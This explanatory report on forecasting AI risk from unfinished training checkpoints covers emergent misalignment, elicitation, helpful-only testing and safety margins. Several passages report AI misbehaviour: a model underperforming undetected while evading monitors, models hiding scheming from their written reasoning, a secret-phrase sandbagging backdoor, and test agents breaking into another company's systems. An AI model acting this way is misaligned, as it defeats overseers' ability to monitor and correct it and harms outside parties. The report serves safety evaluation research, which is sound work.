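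Other studies disagree about how well the effects of earlier training survive. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the effects of safety training largely survived later DPO for helpfulness. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a model similar to o4-mini after extra mid-training on documents about AI systems that misbehave. The model did worse on tests that resembled those documents, but the difference tended to vanish after post-training for reasoning, so a forecast based on the earlier scores would have been too pessimistic.

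Results can also differ between developers. Apollo Research and OpenAI designed a test of whether reinforcement learning makes a model put satisfying its grader ahead of doing the task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the test to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

### Misbehaviour that appears late

Supervised fine-tuning can itself cause a sudden change in behaviour, so the forecast also depends on when the developer takes the checkpoint. Earlier research found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it express violent and deceptive views on unrelated subjects, a result called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters.

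The researchers trained each open model once on secure code and once on insecure code, with two random seeds, and saved checkpoints during training. To measure misalignment, they had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. This comparison separates the effect of insecure code from the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning.

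Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned with one seed. In these seven runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding skill by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached that level by step 8 of 40 but still behaved like the version trained on secure code. By the end, it scored three points lower than that version.

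A developer who tested the model at step 8 would have found the skill almost fully learned and no sign of trouble. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early, which kept at least 90% of the skill in five of the seven cases. A clean test therefore does not rule out trouble after even a short stretch of further training on the same data.

The early checkpoints may not have been entirely safe either. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, so the tendency was already there but had not appeared under neutral prompts. Models with better alignment scores before fine-tuning tended to deteriorate more (a correlation of −0.60), though this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

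Another behaviour may sometimes give an earlier warning. *Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every checkpoint while fine-tuning it on flawed medical or mathematical data. In the medical runs, the model began to make up facts 18 to 22 checkpoints before it showed malicious traits. In the mathematical runs, it also made up facts but did not go on to show malicious traits, so treating made-up facts as a warning would have raised a false alarm.

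### Reasoning that monitors cannot read

Developers often look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower pretraining loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves developers less to read. It also reports that some changes to a model's architecture increase this ability further. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects other evidence for the link with perplexity, a measure calculated from loss. Developers can therefore forecast some of this problem before supervised fine-tuning begins.

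They also need to know how well a model can control its written reasoning, because a model with good control could leave out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. A model with little control at the supervised checkpoint may therefore have more by the end of training. Neither measurement shows whether the model will hide anything, and OpenAI describes both as imperfect proxies for how well monitoring will work.

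## How far can a test of an unfinished model bound the dangers of the finished one?

A test of an unfinished model gives only a rough upper limit on the dangers of the finished one, and the limit holds only if later training adds about as much as it did for earlier models. A high score on an early danger test is reason enough to take precautions, but a low score is weaker evidence that the finished model will be safe, because the test may have missed abilities the model already had and later training may add more.

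Most of these tests cover a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to carry out long tasks without a person guiding each step. They measure what a model can do, unlike the forecasts in the previous section, which concern how it tends to behave.

### Why an early score can be low

A model can fail a test of dangerous capabilities because it lacks the skill, because the testers didn't bring out its full ability, or because it refused to answer. Only a lack of skill is reassuring. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss did on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released version scored 0 because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained further, partly to stop it refusing, scored above the expert baseline of about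 20%.

Safeguards outside the model can distort a score too. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled them instead. Without accounting for the switch, an evaluator would have credited Fable 5 with a score that partly measured Opus 4.8.

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or extra training to find the most a model can do. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) sorts a model's failures by how easy they are to fix. "Spurious" failures have little to do with ability, and a bug fix or a little training would remove them on almost any task. They include refusals, answers in the wrong format, and software that cuts off the instructions. "Real" failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix.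 Fixing a "tradeoff" failure would help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, a model that checks every step may do better on a short task but run out of time on a long one.

Testers first improve the model and its tools on a set of practice tasks until they have dealt with the main causes of failure. They then run separate test tasks. If a failure on these is spurious, they fix the problem and try again, or count the attempt as a success. They count real failures as failures, provided they made a serious effort to fix that kind of failure on the practice tasks.

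How testers treat spurious failures can change a model's score a great deal. Suppose a model completes 8 of 40 tasks, refuses 10, fails 4 because of a faulty tool, and gets the other 18 wrong for lack of skill. Its raw score is 20%. Counting the 14 refusals and tool failures as successes gives 55%. If the testers instead fix the causes of those failures and the model completes half of the 14 tasks, it scores 37.5%. METR describes its categories as informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

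Unfinished models have more spurious failures because they may not yet follow instructions or use tools reliably. METR therefore recommends at least basic fine-tuning for these skills before any test for dangerous capabilities.

A capable model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To check for this, Anthropic had another Claude model grade 1,000 transcripts of danger tests for refusals, deliberate errors and low effort, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a version without safeguards. Such checks may become less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors, though this does not show that it would do so unprompted.

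### Testing with and without safeguards

To rule out refusals as the cause of a low score, developers test "helpful-only" versions, which they train to carry out requests the model would normally refuse. Such a version gives a better estimate of what someone could do after stealing the model, fine-tuning it, or finding a prompt that gets past its safeguards.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards, because either alone can mislead. It describes four possible outcomes.

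| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses dangerous requests | Probably safe to release, even with open weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Complies | May be safe now, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses | May be safe behind restricted access, if the developer can protect the weights |
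| Dangerous ability found | Complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Readers couldn't distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one that refuses if a developer published only the middle column, and they wouldn't know whether the safeguards worked if it published only the first. Bowen and colleagues also point out that tests of the safeguarded model give only a lower bound on the harm it could do, because nobody can find every way around the safeguards.

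For forecasting, the score of the helpful-only version, which isn't trained to refuse, matters more than the public version's. Suppose the public version scores 30 on a test of dangerous capabilities halfway through post-training and 10 at the end, because it has learned to refuse more. The helpful-only version might meanwhile have gone from 35 to 50. Someone forecasting from the public version's scores would expect the danger to fall, even though the underlying ability was rising.

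Developers may train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. The model then never passes through a helpful-only stage, so they have to build a helpful-only version separately. If they do this only at the end, they have no earlier helpful-only result to compare it with.

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' reports in early 2025, few covered models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave detailed results for both versions of o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not state how often it still refused or report the corresponding results with safeguards. Google tested only the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5 for dangers, and DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of either version. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to safeguarded models.

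Practice has since improved, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that outside testers get versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Anthropic has also reported two results from helpful-only versions that would not have appeared in a report on only models that refuse. In July 2026, it reported that the helpful-only version of Opus 5 was still well below the ability needed to run an online influence campaign by itself, while the fully trained model refused to try. By September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called that result inconclusive because scores were close to the test's maximum and the targets were simulated people.

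### How much later work has added

Bounding the finished model's dangers also requires measuring how much a danger score rises after an early test. METR (2024) measured GPT-4's rise on 195 tasks for AI agents, including programming, system administration and research questions, though it chose the tasks for difficulty rather than danger. With the same simple agent software, the pretrained base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 version on 30%. That gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

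METR then tried to improve the agent further with better prompts, more tools, and a reward model that chose the best of eight candidate actions at each step. Success rose 8 points to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain. A tester who had measured the base model at 5% and allowed for the same 8-point gain would have expected at most 13%, but OpenAI's post-training raised the model's success rate to more than twice that.

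The 25-point gain may be too high as a general estimate. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and selected some groups of tasks because a later GPT-4 agent could do some of them. The estimate may also be too low for dangerous abilities, since OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 less on those than on ordinary agent tasks. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, so the 8-point gain METR achieved itself may understate what someone with the weights could achieve.

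The gpt-oss study gives some idea of what such a person could achieve. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars of computing time, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They took a near-final checkpoint of the 120-billion-parameter model and continued its reinforcement learning. They trained one version only to stop refusing, and it kept its general ability. They gave other versions further training, either on biology with a web browser or on cybersecurity challenges with a command line.

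The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored worse on the rest. Across four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although it had trained on examples made to teach that skill.

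The cyber scores hardly changed. The model trained on 264 hacking challenges, then took a separate professional-level set. Its score went up slightly, by less than the margin of error. Imitating successful solutions, choosing among several possible actions and other methods each added four points at most. Without hints, neither this model nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks. (Five tests are few. If they were a random sample of such networks, a model able to complete 45% of them would still fail all five about one time in twenty.)

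Many of the failures in the cyber tests came from wasting time, misusing tools or giving up too early. Several of these count as spurious failures or tradeoffs under METR's guidelines, so a better-run agent might have done more. But training on the challenges had not fixed them. Wallace and colleagues warn that their training data was limited and their agent software simple.

*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" level of biological or cyber risk even after this training. For biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The study supports that conclusion for a nearly finished model. But gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so its small cyber gains don't show how much a checkpoint from before that stage would improve.

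Few developers seem to test versions of their models specially trained for a dangerous task. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate risk as a result. It says that OpenAI is the only company to have committed to such tests, but that there was limited evidence OpenAI was carrying them out.

### When the tested checkpoint is not the released one

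Even small changes late in training can make an early result misleading. The o1 report covered a near-final checkpoint as well as the release version. OpenAI described the changes between them as incremental post-training improvements, such as better instruction following, and judged that its earlier risk tests still applied.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi objected that the risk tests covered a substantially worse model than the released one. The post quotes an OpenAI employee who confirmed that the tests used an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and who added that their purpose was to certify that models were not dangerous, not to show off their abilities. That purpose makes the gap between the two models matter more, because a failure to follow instructions can hide a dangerous skill.

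Some developers are looking for ways to test one checkpoint thoroughly and then use automatic measurements to confirm that later checkpoints have not changed too much. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's report on practices at the large AI companies in the Forum, describes these methods as not yet reliable.

OpenAI's Astra is an example of a more modest use for an early test. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the unfinished model had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened security around the model, monitored all its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new requirements.

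After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on one public test of exploiting known flaws, so the test could not measure any further gain, and the score might have reflected test answers in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and brought in experts to assess the model on a browser and an operating system.

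The August test gave OpenAI enough reason to strengthen its safeguards about three and a half weeks before the company had a firm answer, though the test did not forecast how capable the finished model would be. This worked because OpenAI's policy was to act when it could not rule out danger, without waiting to confirm it.

### Calculating a safety margin

The simplest way to choose a safety margin is to look at how much earlier models gained after the same point in training.

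In an invented example, an unfinished model scores 40 on a danger test with a threshold of 60. Six earlier models gained an average of 12 points between this stage and release, with a standard deviation of 6. The best single forecast for the finished model is 40 + 12 = 52, which is 8 points below the threshold.

If gains follow a normal distribution and the developer knows its mean and spread exactly, 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the forecast. The upper end is 52 + 1.96 × 6, or about 64. But six models give only a rough idea of the mean and the spread. A prediction interval allows for both uncertainties:

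upper end = early score + average gain + t × SD × √(1 + 1/n)

n is the number of earlier models, and t is a multiplier that replaces 1.96 and grows as n gets smaller. For six models, t is 2.57 and the square root is 1.08, so the upper end is 52 + 2.57 × 6 × 1.08, or about 69.

| Method | 95% range for the final score | Chance of finishing above 60 | Highest early score that keeps the range below 60 |
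|---|---|---|---|
| Normal range | 40 to 64 | 9% | 36 |
| Prediction interval from six models | 35 to 69 | 14% | 31 |

With an early score of 40, the developer cannot use either method to rule out the finished model crossing the threshold. To rule it out by the second method, the unfinished model would have to score 31 or less. That leaves a safety margin of 29 points, more than twice the average gain of 12. With thirty earlier models and the same spread, the upper end of the predicted range would fall from 69 to between 64 and 65.

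The calculation depends on assumptions that may not hold in practice. It assumes that the six gains are independent, but successive models from one company share data and methods, so their gains may provide less information than those of six unrelated models. It also assumes that testers worked equally hard on elicitation at both stages and for every model. Finally, it assumes that the gain doesn't depend on the early score. If weak checkpoints tend to gain more, as in the five-checkpoint example at the start of the report, the developer should estimate the gain for a model that starts at 40 instead of using the average.

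The calculation is invalid if the new model is trained by a different method, because the formula treats its gain as one more draw from the same distribution as the previous six. Suppose those six models had only preference training after the early test, and the new one will also get a long run of reinforcement learning. The standard deviation of 6 describes how much gains varied under the old method, and the six cases don't show how much the new method will add. If it adds 35 points, the model will finish at 75, well above either range. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% would widen the interval, but it would still be based on gains from the old method.

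Gains of that size do occur. Reinforcement learning added 35 points to the larger Olmo 3 Instruct model's AIME 2025 score, more than twice what DPO had added in the preceding stage. Before using a new training method, a developer should put the safeguards for the higher risk level in place, then retest the model after a short stretch of the new training.

A developer can also change the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi criticises a change to Anthropic's threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons. It used to cover significant help of any kind to people planning an attack, but now a model must stand in for scarce human experts to reach it. Anthropic called this a clarification in its report on the model, but thezvi considers the new rule weaker because it is harder for a model to reach. In the example, raising the threshold from 60 to 70 would put the whole prediction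 interval below it without making the model any safer.

### When developers have to test again

Any margin eventually runs out as training continues, so safety policies also need a rule for repeating the tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies behind the frontier. Once a model passes the template's first warning scores, the company repeats the full tests at least every six months and on any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested.

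The six-month rule is meant to catch improvements in post-training. A rule based only on pretraining compute would miss them, as would the limits on pretraining loss that OpenAI has proposed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, suggested measuring post-training improvements on the same scale as compute. Their "compute-equivalent gain" is the amount of extra training compute that would improve a model as much as a given post-training technique does. If a new technique helped as much as five times the compute, a company that counted it this way would exceed METR's fourfold limit and have to retest, even if the base model hadn't changed.

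Six months is also a long time at the current pace of progress. Anthropic's best models gained 16 points on the company's capability index between June and November 2026.

Besides tests after training, METR's template requires a company to write a safety case before training a leading model further. The safety case is an evidence-backed argument that the next round of training will not take the model past a danger threshold without the matching safeguards. An outside party must approve it. Because the company has to state its forecast in advance, others can later check whether it was right.

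Anthropic's rules depend more on publication dates. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, and it publishes a system card with each model it releases. If a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last risk report, Anthropic must explain how the model's abilities and tendencies change the report's analysis. None of these rules by itself requires a new test when Anthropic changes its training method partway through a run.

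OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes High and Critical levels. According to the Astra system card, the framework requires safeguards for a model as capable as Astra even when only OpenAI's staff use it. OpenAI also began requiring models to pass alignment tests before internal use and then go through a period of restricted access.

These internal rules matter because some dangers arise before release. Someone could steal an unfinished model's weights, or the model could cause harm during a test. OpenAI describes an incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards to improve security.

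Google's Frontier Safety Framework, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, names dangerous capabilities in advance and uses tests to decide when a model needs more protection. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may also decide in advance how much improvement or elapsed time will trigger fuller testing. The Forum recommends leaving "buffer room" for better elicitation or giving test results an expiry date, but does not say how large the buffer should be. It considers forecasting from early training snapshots difficult and advises treating projections of future ability as indicative only.

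The EU's AI Act leaves many details to a Code of Practice, as Bowen and colleagues explain. The second draft of that code required developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards, and to test its abilities separately from its tendencies. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required reasonable care to prevent serious harm but did not explicitly require results both with and without safeguards.

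### Should outsiders assess the whole training run?

Most outside testing covers a finished or nearly finished model. A training-run assessment would also cover the model's development, including its earlier checkpoints, its training data, and what the developer did when something went wrong.

The main argument for testing earlier checkpoints concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model that begins to scheme during reinforcement learning may at first write out its plans in its reasoning, because the strategy is new to it. With more practice it may no longer need to, especially if training rewards shorter reasoning. It may also learn which kinds of misbehaviour get caught. An assessor who saw only the last checkpoint could then miss a problem that an earlier one would have revealed.

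Developers can hide such a problem without meaning to. If they see alarming reasoning and train the model on examples with more acceptable reasoning, the alarming text may disappear while the goal behind it remains. Even if each fix is sensible, a long series of them selects for a model that looks safe on the developer's tests. A record of the fixes would help an assessor judge how strong that selection had been.

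Nobody has shown that scheming follows this path in a real frontier model. OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it, which is some evidence that models are getting harder to monitor. But the comparison is between two finished models, so it does not show that an early checkpoint of Astra would have been easier to monitor.

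The argument is simpler for abilities that a developer hides on purpose. The developer could train a model to do badly on a danger test unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. An assessor with the training data could search it for the phrase, which an assessor with only the final model would have to guess.

One objection to reviewing a whole training run is the cost. METR (2024) designed its protocol for autonomous abilities with a small team and a budget of a few million dollars in mind, and a whole run could involve far more material. Time should be less of a problem, because assessors could work while training continues, whereas tests of the final model can delay its release. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that detailed tests of a model near a danger threshold can take up to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results are worrying.

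Giving outside assessors access is a harder problem, because training data, reward designs and methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and an outsider who learns a key method cannot unlearn it. Competitors could also use large numbers of reasoning transcripts to train their own models. Developers could reduce these risks by keeping all the material on their own computers and limiting what assessors can take away. They could also start with an old training run, or share only the data from between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

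In the least demanding version, outside assessors write a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its checkpoints and returns the transcripts. The assessors need no access to the training data. The transcripts would show when a worrying tendency appeared, but not whether training had rewarded it. The developer would also know the tests, and the assessors could not follow up an odd result with new questions unless they could use the checkpoints themselves.

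Developers may reply that they already do this work and understand their own systems better than any outsider. Anthropic, for example, reviews its training data for signs that a model is cheating, lying, or thinking about how it will be graded. Outsiders would need time to build comparable expertise, and nobody yet has a confirmed case of scheming to test methods on. But a company under pressure to release a model has less reason to look for problems that do not affect the product, and others cannot easily check its claim that it found none.
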